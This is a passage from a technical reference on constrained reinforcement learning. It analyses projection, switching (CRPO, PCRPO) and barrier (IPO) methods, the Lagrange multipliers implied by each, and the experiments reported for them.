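Suppose that two parameters, x and y, each add 1 to the cost per unit, and that the agent's behaviour is more sensitive to y, so that H has 1 and 4 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Suppose also that, at some policy on the cost limit, both parameters add the same reward per unit. Raising one slightly and lowering the other by the same amount then gains nothing, and the KL version stays at this policy. The Euclidean version moves away from it, because its reward step raises x four times as much as y and its projection then lowers both by the same amount, so overall x rises and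 y falls. If returns diminish, this continues until y adds four times as much reward per unit as x. The algorithm then stops, even though lowering x slightly and raising y by the same amount would increase the reward without changing the cost.

If x earns 1 per unit and y earns 4, the ratio ν/η at that stopping point is 1, yet an agent allowed slightly more cost could use it on y and gain 4 per unit. The Euclidean version's projection problem still has a multiplier, but it need not correspond to any consistent exchange rate between reward and cost.

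A KKT point may be a poor solution, so stopping at one is not always an advantage. In an artificial problem with unlimited reward, Yang and colleagues show that the KL version gets stuck at the constraint limit while the Euclidean version keeps improving. The Euclidean correction also avoids computing H⁻¹b, which is hard to do accurately when H is badly conditioned, that is, when behaviour is far more sensitive to some parameter changes than to others.

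### Updates from inside and outside the limit

If the current policy respects the limit, the KL version has the same worst-case cost as CPO. This is because, when the policies that respect the limit form a convex set, projecting onto that set cannot take the agent further from the current policy than the reward step did. The average KL divergence therefore stays below δ. Even with the small δ of 0.0001 that Yang and colleagues used, the worst-case bound is too loose to certify safety.

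They also prove a bound for policies that are over the limit, which CPO lacks:

J_C(new policy) ≤ d + √(2(δ + c²/(2S)))γε/(1 − γ)².

The added term c²/(2S) is the KL divergence needed to return to the limit from an excess of c. In the two-parameter example at a cost of 1.05, it is about 0.0003, which is more than δ. A policy far over the limit can thus return in one update only by moving to where its estimates are less reliable. The proof also assumes that the violation is small, so it applies least to these policies.

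### The 2020 experiments

Yang and colleagues used two simulated-robot tasks and two traffic tasks. The robot tasks were Circle and Gather from the CPO experiments, each run with a point mass and, separately, with a four-legged robot. In one traffic task, the agent controlled the lights in a grid of streets and earned reward for traffic flow, but no light was supposed to stay red for more than 7 seconds. In the other, it steered autonomous vehicles through a bottleneck and was supposed to keep human drivers from crawling for more than 10 seconds.

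The baselines were CPO, Trust Region Policy Optimization (TRPO), and two other methods, one with a learned multiplier and one with a fixed multiplier. TRPO takes the same reward step as PCPO but does not enforce the limit. Overall, PCPO had about 3.5 times less constraint violation and 15% more reward than earlier methods. For the same reward, it had 66 times less violation than CPO in the point-mass Circle task and 15 times less in the point-mass Gather task.

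These figures give the undiscounted cost of each policy, averaged over five training runs, not the amount by which it exceeded the limit. For some comparisons, Yang and colleagues added up this cost over all updates. The total includes cost within the limit, so a method can do well by staying far below the limit, which the constraint doesn't require.

The choice of δ also favoured PCPO. All methods used 0.0001, a hundredth of the value in the 2017 experiments. A CPO recovery step can lower the cost by at most √(2δS), so each step could achieve only a tenth as much, while PCPO could still return to the limit at once. None of the methods used cost shaping. The published comparison with Lagrangian methods covers only the two point-mass tasks, where the learned multiplier made the cost fluctuate and limited the reward.

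PCPO still outperformed CPO when Yang and colleagues cut the data for each update to 1%, although both reward and cost fluctuated more. Its worst result was on the traffic-light task, where the KL version violated the constraint more than TRPO, which ignores it. Yang and colleagues traced this to H, which was so badly conditioned that ten iterations of the conjugate gradient method gave a poor estimate of H⁻¹b. Using twenty iterations reduced both the error and the violation. In the tasks with more complex agents, the Euclidean version generally satisfied the constraint better, while the KL version improved reward more steadily.

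### Slowing down before the limit

PCPO lets the agent approach the limit at full speed and corrects it on arrival. *Control-Barrier-Function-Based Design of Gradient Flows for Constrained Nonlinear Programming* (Allibhoy and Cortés, 2022) presents a method that slows the approach, called the safe gradient flow. It applies to constrained optimization in general and describes continuous motion rather than separate updates. It uses a control barrier function, a device from control engineering that restricts how fast a system may approach the edge of its safe region.

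In the terms used here, the parameters move with a velocity ξ. The flow chooses the ξ closest to the reward gradient g that satisfies bᵀξ ≤ −αc. Below the limit, c is negative, so the cost may rise at a rate of at most α times the remaining room. Above the limit, the cost has to fall. With one constraint the solution is

ξ = g − λb, with λ = max(0, (gᵀb + αc)/(bᵀb)).

With α = 10, the one-choice agent at x = 0.45 has λ = 4.75 and moves at a speed of 0.5, compared with 10 if there were no limit. As x approaches 0.5, λ rises towards 5. When H is the identity matrix, PCPO's update is one step of length η along this flow with α = 1/η. In the example, α is then 100, which gives the 2.5 in the table above.

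Mestres, Marzabal and Cortés (2025), in *Anytime Safe Reinforcement Learning*, turned the flow into a learning algorithm. Because a learning algorithm takes finite steps, they had to allow for the curvature of the cost. Each update finds the ξ closest to g that satisfies

αc + bᵀξ + ½β‖ξ‖² ≤ 0,

and then changes the parameters by hξ, where h is the step size. This is a small convex program with a quadratic objective and a quadratic constraint, and for a single limit it has a closed-form solution.

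The term with β pays for the curvature. If the cost gradient changes by at most K per unit of parameter change, the true excess after the step is at most c + h bᵀξ + ½Kh²‖ξ‖². Using the constraint to replace bᵀξ gives

new excess ≤ (1 − αh)c − ½h(β − Kh)‖ξ‖².

If the current policy is within the limit and h is below both 1/α and β/K, neither term can be positive, so the new policy also stays within the limit. Unlike CPO's estimate, this argument uses the actual expected cost, so K also covers the effect of visiting different states.

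### What the anytime guarantee assumes

An algorithm is anytime safe if training can stop after any update with a policy that stays within the limit. The inequality above proves this when the costs and gradients are exact. In practice, the agent has to estimate them from runs, so the guarantee holds only with some probability.

*Off-Policy Reinforcement Learning with Anytime Safety Guarantees via Robust Safe Gradient Flow* (Mestres, Marzabal and Cortés, 2025) extends the method to several constraints and to data from earlier policies. Its guarantee requires bounded rewards and costs, a policy that changes smoothly with its parameters, a small enough step size and a program that has a solution. The program always has a solution when the policy is within the limit, since ξ = 0 is allowed, but it may have none when the policy is above the limit. In the one-choice example with α = 10 and β =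 1, it has no solution once the cost exceeds 1.2.

The guarantee also requires a minimum number of runs per update, which grows with the inverse square of a safety margin. This margin combines the room below the limit with the size of the step. In their navigation task, with a margin of 0.1 and a 98% chance that the next policy is safe, the condition on the cost estimate alone would require about a million runs per update, but they collected 100. A second condition, on the estimated gradient of the cost, would require far more than a million. As the agent settles at a solution on the limit, the margin shrinks to zero and the required number of runs grows without bound. The formula they prove for K also contains a factor of about 1,000 in this task, so the guarantee would cover only steps far smaller than the 0.1 they used.

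The algorithm reuses old runs by reweighting them according to how likely the new policy is to take the same actions. The guarantee for this assumes that every policy gives every action at least some fixed probability. The reweighting is noisy and helped substantially only when Mestres and colleagues clipped the weights to between 0.8 and 1.2. But clipping biases the estimates, and the proof relies on unbiased ones.

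The experiments in the first of the two papers went much better than these bounds would suggest. The agents had to reach a target in a small two-dimensional world without hitting obstacles. One could move freely and started with a safe policy, while the other drove like a wheeled robot and usually started with an unsafe one. The percentages are the share of policies during training with an estimated cost within the limit, averaged over five training runs, and a reward closer to zero is better:

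| Method | Free movement: safe policies | Reward | Wheeled robot: safe policies | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned multiplier, starting at 0 | 26.7% | −53.0 | 2.2% | −60.5 |
| Learned multiplier, starting at 4 | 85.4% | −55.5 | 83.3% | −60.7 |
| CPO | 99.9% | −41.3 | 99.7% | −61.5 |
| Safe gradient flow | 99.96% | −40.0 | 99.8% | −48.0 |

The flow was barely safer than CPO, and its clearest advantage was a higher reward on the wheeled robot. The method with a learned multiplier did far worse, but Mestres and colleagues report only one pair of step sizes for it. Even with 10 runs per update, fewer than 0.4% of the flow's policies were unsafe, which the researchers take as a sign that their bounds are too cautious for this task.

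### The multiplier inside the program

The program yields a multiplier at every update. For a single limit, Mestres and colleagues write the solution in a form equivalent to

ξ = (g − λb)/(1 + βλ),

where λ is the multiplier of the program's constraint. At x = 0.45 with α = 10 and β = 1, λ is about 3.9. It is lower than the flow's 4.75 because dividing by 1 + βλ also slows the agent down.

Allibhoy and Cortés interpret these quantities as approximations to the multipliers of the original problem, so they describe their flow as a primal-dual method. Mestres and colleagues also compare the learning algorithm to primal-dual methods, but say the key difference is that it adjusts both λ and the step size at each update to keep the next policy within the limit. Its λ also needs no starting value, whereas a learned multiplier that starts too low causes violations.

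When the updates stop, ξ is zero and the formula reduces to g = λb. This λ is a KKT multiplier of the original problem, the same number a Lagrangian method would have to learn to settle at that policy. In the one-choice example, λ is 5.

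## Methods that switch between reward steps and constraint steps

The trust-region and projection methods combine reward and cost in any update that the limit affects, and the calculation produces a multiplier. In a switching method, each update either raises reward without accounting for cost or lowers a cost without accounting for reward.

*Mirror Descent and Convex Optimization Problems With Non-Smooth Inequality Constraints* (Bayandina, Dvurechensky and colleagues, 2017) credits the idea of switching between the two kinds of step to Polyak, who proposed it for convex problems. *CRPO* (Xu, Liang and Lan, 2021) brought it to reinforcement learning as constraint-rectified policy optimization.

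### The algorithm

CRPO works as follows:

1. Start from any policy, with an empty list N₀.
2. Estimate the action values of the current policy for the reward and for each cost, and use them to estimate its expected costs.
3. If every estimated cost is at most its limit plus a tolerance η, add the current policy to N₀ and take one step that raises reward.
4. Otherwise, pick any cost that is above its limit plus η and take one step that lowers it.
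5. After T updates, output a policy drawn at random from N₀, with equal chances for all.

Reward steps and constraint steps are both unconstrained updates, so any ordinary policy optimizer, such as TRPO, can take them. The initial policy does not have to satisfy the limits. Xu and colleagues see the immediate switch between steps as the main advantage over a learned multiplier, which is slow to adjust when the cost changes.

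In the one-choice example, let η = 0 and let each step change x by 0.001 times the gradient, as in the earlier example of a learned multiplier. A reward step raises x by 0.01 and a constraint step lowers it by 0.002. Starting on the limit, CRPO repeats this cycle:

| x | Cost | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| 0.500 | 1.000 | Reward |
| 0.510 | 1.020 | Constraint |
| 0.508 | 1.016 | Constraint |
| 0.506 | 1.012 | Constraint |
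| 0.504 | 1.008 | Constraint |
| 0.502 | 1.004 | Constraint |

The sixth update brings x back to 0.5. Five of every six policies exceed the limit, and the sixth is exactly on it. CRPO exceeds the limit more often than the learned-multiplier method did, but by much less. With the learned multiplier, about half of the policies exceeded the limit, and the cost peaked at about 1.32.

Smaller steps make the violations smaller but not less frequent. With steps a tenth as long, the cost peaks at 1.002, and five policies in six still exceed the limit of 1. A designer could keep the whole cycle at or below 1 by having the algorithm switch at 0.98 instead.

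### The theorem and the random draw

Xu and colleagues prove their main result for the tabular case, with finitely many states and actions and a policy that stores one score for each action in each state. An action's probability is proportional to the exponential of its score. A reward step adds α/(1 − γ) times the estimated action value to each score, where α is the step size, and a constraint step subtracts the same multiple of the action value for the cost. Both steps use the natural policy gradient, the direction H⁻¹g that TRPO also uses.

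Let |S| and |A| be the numbers of states and actions. If α and η both shrink in proportion to 1/√T, then with high probability the output satisfies

best reward within the limits − expected reward of the output ≤ C√(|S||A|) / ((1 − γ)^1.5 √T),

and the same kind of bound holds for the amount by which its expected cost exceeds each limit. The constant C depends on the largest reward or cost per step and on how far the first policy is from the best one. The theorem requires a policy that meets the limits, but not a strictly feasible one. The best reward here is the global optimum, not just the reward at a KKT point.

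The constants are large. In a problem with 100 states, four actions, γ = 0.9 and rewards and costs of at most 1 per step, no policy can have a discounted cost above 10. The formula requires more than 100 million updates to guarantee a violation of at most about 1. Each update also needs its own estimate of the action values, which takes a number of iterations roughly proportional to T. Halving the guaranteed error therefore takes about four times as many updates and sixteen times as much total computation.

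The draw from N₀ matters because the last policy may exceed the cost limit. Suppose the one-choice agent starts at x = 0 and makes 1,000 updates. It finishes at x = 0.508, over the limit. N₀ contains 209 policies, all within the limit, because CRPO adds a policy only after checking its cost. Restricting the output to N₀ therefore keeps the cost within the limit, at least when the estimates are accurate.

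The policy is drawn at random because of the reward guarantee. The proof bounds the average reward of the policies in N₀, which equals the expected reward of a uniform draw. In the example, 50 of the 209 policies come from the updates that raise x from 0 to 0.49, so the average reward is 4.39 instead of 5. After 10,000 updates it is 4.93, but a single draw can still produce one of the early, poor policies. In this example, the most recent policy in N₀ would be a better choice, but the theorem does not cover it.

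A long run could add very few policies to N₀, so that the average would cover only those few. Xu and colleagues address this by showing that either N₀ receives a policy in at least half of the updates, or the average reward of its policies is at least that of the best policy within the limits. The second case is possible because the tolerance lets policies in N₀ exceed the limits. In the one-choice example, a policy in N₀ can have a cost of 1 + η and therefore a reward of 5(1 + η).

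The theorem extends to a policy represented by a two-layer neural network in which only the first layer is trained. The bounds keep their 1/√T term, under which violations decline faster than theorists had then proved for a comparable Lagrangian method. They also gain an error proportional to m^(−1/8), where m is the width of the network, so halving that error requires a network 256 times as wide. The proof assumes that an infinitely wide network of this kind can represent the action values of every policy.

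### Cartpole and Acrobot

Xu and colleagues tested CRPO on two small control tasks, each with two costs. In Cartpole, the agent moves a cart to keep a pole upright and earns a reward of 1 for every step, up to 200 steps. One cost counts the steps the cart spends in five narrow zones of the track, and the other counts the steps on which the pole leans by more than 6 degrees. In Acrobot, the agent swings a two-link pendulum and earns 1 whenever its tip is at a set height. The costs count the steps on which the agent applies torque while one link swings in a forbidden direction.

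Xu and colleagues compared CRPO with a method that learns a multiplier. Both methods used TRPO for their policy steps and a network with two hidden layers of 128 units. The results are averages over 10 training runs. The multiplier started at zero. Xu and colleagues tried learning rates for it between 0.0001 and 0.01 and reported the best for each task, 0.005 in Cartpole and 0.0005 in Acrobot. CRPO used η = 0.5 in both tasks.

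CRPO brought the costs under their limits sooner than the learned multiplier did, then kept them almost exactly at those limits. The learned multiplier also led to an acceptable policy by the end, but during training it enforced the limits too strictly or too loosely, and the agent earned less reward. The best learning rate differed tenfold between two simple tasks, which supports the complaint that multipliers are hard to tune.

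In Acrobot, values of the tolerance η from 0.5 to 10 gave nearly identical learning curves, and Xu and colleagues conclude that it needs little tuning. But η = 10 permits a cost 10 above the limit, which may have made no visible difference only because an episode lasts 500 steps and costs can run into the hundreds. On a task with a limit of 1, as in the one-choice example, η = 10 would remove the constraint. The baseline was also a plain learned multiplier, without the damping terms that Stooke and colleagues had already proposed. Later benchmarks, run by independent researchers, are a better guide to CRPO's violation rates.

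### Recovering the multiplier from the steps

In the one-choice cycle, CRPO takes five constraint steps for every reward step, and this ratio equals the shadow price, 5. They match because the cycle returns to its starting point only if the constraint steps together undo the reward step, and the number of constraint steps needed depends on how steep the reward is compared with the cost.

Bayandina and colleagues show how to calculate the multiplier for convex problems in general. Suppose that each step changes the parameters by h times a gradient, where h can differ from step to step. Their estimate is

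λ̄ = (sum of h over the constraint steps) / (sum of h over the reward steps).

With several limits, each one has its own sum in the numerator. If h is constant, the formula reduces to a ratio of step counts, but in general the counts alone can mislead. The following table applies three rules for choosing h to the one-choice example:

| Rule for h | Reward step | Constraint step | Steps per cycle (reward, constraint) | Ratio of summed h |
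|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant, h = 0.001 | x rises by 0.01 | x falls by 0.002 | 1, 5 | 5 |
| Equal step lengths, as in a trust region | x rises by 0.02 | x falls by 0.02 | 1, 1 | 5 |
| Bayandina and colleagues, tolerance 0.1 | x rises by 0.01 | x falls by 0.05 | 5, 1 | 5 |

The third rule sets h to the tolerance divided by the squared length of the gradient, which makes steps longer where the gradient is small. The share of policies above the switching point is five in six under the first rule, one in two under the second and one in six under the third. The step rule therefore affects how often a switching method exceeds its threshold, but it doesn't affect the multiplier. The second rule resembles the TRPO steps used in the Cartpole and Acrobot experiments. A raw count of steps from those runs would not have given the multiplier.

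The proof compares the algorithm with an arbitrary fixed point u. Write J and J_C for the reward and cost at the current parameters θ, let θ⁺ be the parameters after the step, and let M be the length of the gradient in use. If reward is a concave function of the parameters and cost a convex one, a reward step satisfies

h(J(u) − J(θ)) ≤ ½‖θ − u‖² − ½‖θ⁺ − u‖² + ½h²M².

In words, if u earns more reward than θ, the step moves the parameters closer to u, apart from an error due to the step's length. A constraint step satisfies the same inequality with h(J_C(θ) − J_C(u)) on the left.

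The next move is to add up these inequalities over the whole run. The distances cancel in pairs, leaving at most the initial one, which is bounded by a constant Θ². Let A be the sum of h over the reward steps, B the sum over the constraint steps, ε the tolerance and J̄ the average reward at the reward steps, weighted by h. Every constraint step starts from a cost above d + ε, so

A(J(u) − J̄) + B(d + ε − J_C(u)) ≤ Θ² + ½ε(A + B).

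The algorithm stops once ½ε(A + B) has reached Θ², which makes the right-hand side at most ε(A + B). Subtracting εB from both sides and dividing by A gives

J(u) − λ̄(J_C(u) − d) ≤ J̄ + ε for every u.

The left-hand side is the Lagrangian with multiplier λ̄ = B/A, so no choice of parameters can raise it more than ε above the algorithm's own average reward. In this sense, λ̄ is approximately optimal. The guarantee holds after at most 2M²Θ²/ε² steps, where M is now the largest gradient length, and the algorithm never uses λ̄. For the one-choice example with a tolerance of 0.1 and a start at x = 0, the bound is 10,000 steps.

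*Primal subgradient methods with predefined stepsizes* (Nesterov, 2023) proves similar results for several switching methods and adds up only the later steps. The one-choice agent that starts at x = 0 shows why this helps. Over its 1,000 updates, it takes 791 constraint steps and 209 reward steps, a ratio of only 3.8, because it takes only reward steps during the initial climb. Over the last 500 updates, the ratio is 4.95.

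One of Nesterov's methods takes its constraint step by projecting onto a linearized limit, and it uses the projection's multiplier as h. PCPO's ratio ν/η, from the previous section, has the same form for one reward step and one projection.

The accuracy of the recovered multiplier depends on how much room the limits leave. Nesterov shows that the error in the dual value, which is the maximum of the Lagrangian for a given multiplier, grows with the size of the optimal multiplier. A strictly feasible point bounds that size. Without one, there may be no optimal multiplier at all. In Nesterov's example, the problem is to minimize y over the points (x, y) of a disc of radius 1, subject to x ≥ 1. Only the point (1, 0) is feasible. Loosening the requirement to x ≥ 0.99 lets y fall by 0.14, which is 14 times the change in the limit, and loosening it to x ≥ 0.9999 lets y fall by 141 times the change.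 The shadow price has no finite value, so the ratio of steps has no finite value to converge to.

Grimmer and Li (2023), in *Some Primal-Dual Theory for Subgradient Methods for Strongly Convex Optimization*, go further for problems in which the functions curve by at least a fixed amount everywhere. They define a second algorithm that explicitly uses the Lagrangian to build a bound on the best attainable value, and prove that it visits the same points as the switching method. In their words, the multipliers are "implicitly built by this classic method (at no added cost)". Their weights differ from the step sizes. With one standard schedule of shrinking steps, update k has weight k + 1, so later steps count for more. Their convergence result also assumes a strictly feasible point.

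For this class of problems, then, whether the algorithm has a multiplier depends only on which of two equivalent descriptions someone writes down.

### Whether the argument carries over to CRPO

Reward is not concave in a policy's scores and cost is not convex in them, so the convex proofs do not apply directly to CRPO. Xu and colleagues do not discuss recovering a multiplier. The derivation below is this reference's own and uses an inequality from their proof.

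Suppose that CRPO evaluates each policy exactly, that there is one cost, and that the step size α is constant. Let π_t be the policy at update t, and let D_t(π) be the KL divergence of π_t from some fixed policy π, averaged over the states that π visits. Xu and colleagues show that a reward step satisfies

α(J(π) − J(π_t)) ≤ D_t(π) − D_{t+1}(π) + Gα², with G = 2c²|S||A|/(1 − γ)³,

where c is the largest reward or cost per step. A constraint step satisfies the same inequality with α(J_C(π_t) − J_C(π)) on the left. They state it with the best policy within the limits in the place of π, but no step of the proof uses the fact that this policy is the best one or that it respects the limits. The inequality therefore holds for every π, as the convex argument requires.

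The rest goes as before, with KL divergence in place of squared distance. Let n_R and n_C be the numbers of reward and constraint steps, λ̂ = n_C/n_R, and J̄ the average reward of the policies in N₀. Let K be the largest possible value of D_0(π), which is at most ln|A| if the first policy gives every action the same probability. Adding up all T updates gives

n_R(J(π) − J̄) + n_C(d + η − J_C(π)) ≤ K/α + GαT.

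If η is at least K/(αT) + Gα, the right-hand side is at most η(n_R + n_C), and so

J(π) − λ̂(J_C(π) − d) ≤ J̄ + η for every policy π.

The same condition ensures that n_R is not zero. The tolerance in Xu and colleagues' theorem is large enough to meet this condition, provided the term for the distance from the first policy covers every π, not only the best one.

This bounds the dual value at λ̂ in terms of J̄. The policies in N₀ may exceed the limit by η, so J̄ can be above the best reward within the limit. Raising the limit by η raises the best reward by at most λ*η, where λ* is an optimal multiplier, so J̄ is above the best reward within the original limit by at most this amount. The dual value at λ̂ is therefore within (1 + λ*)η of its minimum. A finite λ* always exists here because a CMDP with finitely many states and actions is a linear program in how often the agent takes each action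 in each state, and a linear program that has a solution also has optimal multipliers.

In the one-choice example, the dual value at λ exceeds its minimum by |λ − 5|, so the ratio of step counts must lie within 6η of 5. Tabular CRPO gives a ratio of 5 once it has reached the limit. A reward step raises the risky action's score by 10α and a constraint step lowers it by 2α, so it again takes five constraint steps to undo one reward step.

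A dual value close to the minimum does not always determine the multiplier. If the limit in the example were 2, every λ from 0 to 5 would be optimal, but CRPO would take no constraint steps, so its ratio would be 0.

Exact evaluation is the easiest assumption to relax. Estimation errors add terms to the inequality, and Xu and colleagues show that enough evaluation steps keep these terms small. A varying step size is also harmless if α is constant within the run or if the sums use the actual step sizes, with the error terms adjusted to match. The assumption of a tabular policy is harder to relax. It lets each step change the scores in one state without affecting any other state, which is why the divergences from every comparison policy cancel when the inequalities are added.

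All states share a neural network's parameters, so a step that raises an action's probability in one state also changes the policy in other states, and these side effects do not cancel. The very wide networks of the second theorem are probably close enough to a table for the argument to hold with a larger error, but nobody has proved the inequality for the networks that practitioners train. Some common optimizers also rescale the gradient separately for each parameter, so there is no single h to add up. Since a network may be unable to represent some policies, the constrained problem over its parameters can also have a duality gap.

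A weaker, local argument does apply to networks. Suppose training settles into a region small enough that the reward gradient g and the cost gradient b stay nearly constant, and the policy moves back and forth across the limit. Over many updates the parameters have almost no net movement, so the summed reward steps and the summed constraint steps must nearly cancel. If both kinds of step use the same matrix H, then g ≈ λ̂b, where λ̂ is again the ratio of the summed h. This is the KKT condition from the first section, so λ̂ is a multiplier for the policy around which training has settled, although that policy may be far from the best one.

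CRPO thus has an implied multiplier. The algorithm neither stores nor computes it, but one can calculate it from a log of the steps whenever one of these arguments applies. Although no single update trades reward against cost, the sequence of updates does, at a rate of 5 units of reward per unit of cost in the one-choice example.

### Softer switching

Switching abruptly between reward and constraint steps wastes effort when their gradients conflict, because each kind of step partly reverses the other. *Balance Reward and Safety Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Gu, Sel and colleagues, 2024) proposes PCRPO, a softer version of CRPO with a band around the cost limit. The agent takes reward steps when the cost is below the band, constraint steps when it is above, and steps that use both gradients when it is inside.

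How the update combines them depends on the angle between g, which raises reward, and −b, which lowers cost. If the angle is at most 90 degrees, PCRPO takes a weighted average of the two, with weights of one half in Gu and colleagues' analysis. If the angle is larger, the two directions conflict. PCRPO then first removes from each the part that works against the other, which gives

g − (gᵀb/bᵀb)b for reward and −b + (gᵀb/gᵀg)g for cost.

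To first order, a step along the average of these two directions neither lowers reward nor raises cost.

With equal weights, the combined update is a multiple of g − λb, where

λ = (1 + gᵀb/bᵀb) / (1 + gᵀb/gᵀg).

PCRPO therefore reintroduces a multiplier, implied by each update in the band, much like those of CPO and PCPO. In the earlier two-parameter example, where each unit of y adds 3 to the reward and nothing to the cost, λ is about 5.07. The update lowers x very slightly, and almost all of it goes into raising y. When the gradients do not conflict, the plain average corresponds to λ = 1, whatever the units of reward and cost. This is less arbitrary than it looks, because the step that lowers cost does not then reduce reward.

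Gu and colleagues justify the projection by arguing that, when the gradients conflict, the combined update is at least as long as the plain average. This is true if g and b have the same length, but not in general. In the two-parameter example, the plain average has a length of 4.3 and the projected update has a length of 1.8. The projection is still preferable there, because the plain average would raise x and increase the cost.

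The projection removes the oscillation, but it can also make the final policy depend on the edge of the band rather than on the limit itself. In the original one-choice example, the two gradients point in opposite directions, so both projected directions are zero and the agent stops wherever it enters the band. If the band covers costs from 0.9 to 1.1, an agent that climbs from below could stop at a cost of 0.9, giving up a tenth of the attainable reward.

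Gu and colleagues report that PCRPO balanced reward and cost better than several earlier methods, both on a benchmark of simulated robots that they built and on an existing one called Omnisafe. However, Wagner, Kanwar and Ong (2025) argue in *SB-TRPO* that when violations are frequent or hard to eliminate, CRPO and PCRPO work almost exclusively on lowering cost, and the agent makes little progress on its task. Such a run has many constraint steps for each reward step, and so a very high implied multiplier. If the cost never comes within its tolerance, CRPO takes no reward steps and N₀ stays empty.

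### Switching with data from earlier policies

CRPO's theorems assume that the agent evaluates each policy from scratch. This takes a lot of data on a complicated robot, and many practitioners prefer off-policy learners, which also reuse data from earlier policies. Xu and colleagues list one such learner, soft actor-critic (SAC), among the optimizers CRPO can use, but their proofs do not cover it.

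*SPiDR* (As, Qu and colleagues, 2025) uses this combination to train robots in simulation to respect a cost limit in the real world without further training. Domain randomization, a common approach, trains the agent in many simulators with slightly different physics, but the average cost over these simulators can be lower than the real cost. *SPiDR* proves that the real cost is at most the simulated cost plus a term that grows with the mismatch between simulated and real physics.

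Since nobody can measure that mismatch in advance, SPiDR estimates it from disagreement among simulators. At each step, several simulators with different physics predict the next state, and the method adds the variance of their predictions, times a fixed weight, to the cost. If the added term is large enough to cover the true mismatch, any policy that meets the limit with the higher cost also meets it in reality. Like CPO's cost shaping, this makes the constraint stricter and leaves the algorithm that enforces it unchanged. For that algorithm, As and colleagues used either CRPO or a learned multiplier, usually together with SAC.

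The policies were tested on a remote-controlled race car, with five trials per policy, and on a four-legged Unitree Go1 robot, with ten. SPiDR kept the real cost within its limit on both. Ordinary domain randomization met the limit in simulation but far exceeded it on the hardware. Under a competing method designed for uncertain physics, run with its default settings, the Go1 followed its commands in only about 12% of trials and fell in the rest, whereas it completed every trial under SPiDR.

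CRPO also worked when the policy's only input was three small greyscale camera frames. The task was to swing up a pole on a simulated cart, and the agent stayed within the limit even though the physics differed between training and testing. However, the cost penalty still used the simulator's true state. Training took about 33 minutes, compared with 30 without the penalty.

These experiments show that switching is practical well beyond the setting of its theorems, but they provide little evidence that switching made the policies safe. When As and colleagues replaced SAC with another learner and used a learned multiplier, the Go1 policy also stayed within its limit on the real robot. In both cases, only policies trained without the added cost exceeded the limit.

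## Interior-point and barrier methods

Barrier methods respond to cost earlier than CPO, which responds only when the next full step would break the limit, and CRPO, which responds only after a policy has broken it. They add a term to the objective that falls without bound as the expected cost approaches its limit, which slows the policy's approach to the limit. They are called interior-point methods because their solutions stay strictly inside the limit.

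The usual choice is a logarithm. For one limit, the agent maximizes

J(π) + (1/t) log(d − J_C(π)),

where t is a positive number that the designer picks and d − J_C(π) is the slack, the room left below the limit. The logarithm changes slowly when there is plenty of slack and plunges as the slack runs out. *Analysis of approximate linear programming solution to Markov decision problem* (2025) gives the classical result that the solution converges to that of the original constrained problem as the weight on the barrier, here 1/t, shrinks.

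### The multiplier inside the barrier

*IPO* (Liu, Ding and Liu, 2019) introduced this idea to reinforcement learning as Interior-point Policy Optimization. It adds the barrier to the objective of Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a popular algorithm that keeps each new policy close to the old one. PPO does this by clipping its objective, so once an action's probability has changed by more than a set fraction, changing it further brings no extra gain. IPO therefore doesn't need the matrix H that makes CPO computationally demanding, and each additional limit only adds another logarithm.

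The objective contains no multiplier, but its gradient does. With g and b again as the gradients of reward and cost, the direction of steepest ascent is

g − λb, with λ = 1/(t(d − J_C(π))).

Liu and colleagues define this λ in their own proof. Unlike a learned multiplier, it has no memory, because it depends only on t and the current slack. For the one-choice example with t = 20:

| x | Slack | λ | Gradient of the objective |
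|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.05 | 9.9 |
| 0.45 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 9 |
| 0.49 | 0.02 | 2.5 | 5 |
| 0.495 | 0.01 | 5 | 0 |
| 0.499 | 0.002 | 25 | −40 |

The agent stops at x = 0.495, where λ equals the shadow price. Its reward is 4.95, which is below the best attainable by 0.05, or 1/t. With t = 1 it would stop at x = 0.4 and with t = 100 at x = 0.499, but λ would be 5 in both cases. The choice of t therefore affects how much reward the agent gives up, but not the rate at which it trades reward against cost.

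At its stopping point, the barrier method satisfies every KKT condition except complementary slackness. The product of λ and the slack is 1/t instead of zero, so λ is positive even when the limit doesn't bind. If the limit in the example were 3, the agent would always take the risky action, leaving a slack of 1, and λ would be 0.05 instead of 0.

### The bound on lost reward

Liu and colleagues prove that with m limits, IPO's reward is at most m/t below that of the best constrained solution. For one limit, let π be the policy at which the gradient of the barrier objective is zero, and let λ be its implied multiplier. The proof treats π as a maximizer of the Lagrangian at this λ, where the Lagrangian's value is J(π) + λ(d − J_C(π)) = J(π) + 1/t. The maximum of the Lagrangian is never below the best constrained reward, so J(π) is at most 1/t below that reward. Each additional limit adds another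 1/t to the bound.

The weak step is the claim that π maximizes the Lagrangian, because a zero gradient shows only that π is a stationary point. For a neural network, that point could be a local maximum below the best one. Suppose the reward rises to 1 at x = 0.1, falls back to 0 at x = 0.2 and then climbs to 3 at the limit, x = 0.5. An agent that starts at x = 0 and takes small steps stops near 0.1 and earns about 2 less than the maximum, although the bound on this gap for t = 20 is 0.05.

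The bound also applies to PPO's clipped objective, which estimates the reward of policies near the current one, so it doesn't directly limit how far the final policy's reward is below the optimum.

### Policies outside the limit

If a policy exceeds the limit, the slack is negative and the logarithm is undefined. The formula for λ still produces a number, but it has the wrong sign. At x = 0.505 it gives −5, so an update that used it would increase the cost faster than if there were no limit.

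Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2022), in *Penalized Proximal Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, object that IPO must start from a policy within the limit, which designers often don't have, or use a separate recovery phase like CPO's. Programmers can also set λ to a large fixed value whenever the slack is zero or negative, which turns the barrier into an ordinary penalty there, or replace the logarithm with a function defined for all slack values.

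For one task in the original experiments, Liu and colleagues report that an untrained policy had a cost of about 0.8, and their main test on that task used a limit of 0.1. Training therefore probably started where the barrier is undefined, but their algorithm includes no step for this case.

### The 2019 experiments

Liu and colleagues compared IPO with CPO and with a learned multiplier that used the same clipped objective as IPO. They used three simulated-robot tasks and a small grid world, with ten training runs for each. In the robot tasks, IPO earned more reward than CPO and had a lower constraint cost, although CPO converged faster. The learned multiplier matched IPO in the Gather task, with large fluctuations during training, but did worst of the three in the Circle task. The researchers say its starting value and learning rate suited that task badly, so the result mainly shows that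 these settings are hard to choose.

Tuning t was easier because reward and cost both rose with t, so Liu and colleagues could find a good value by binary search.

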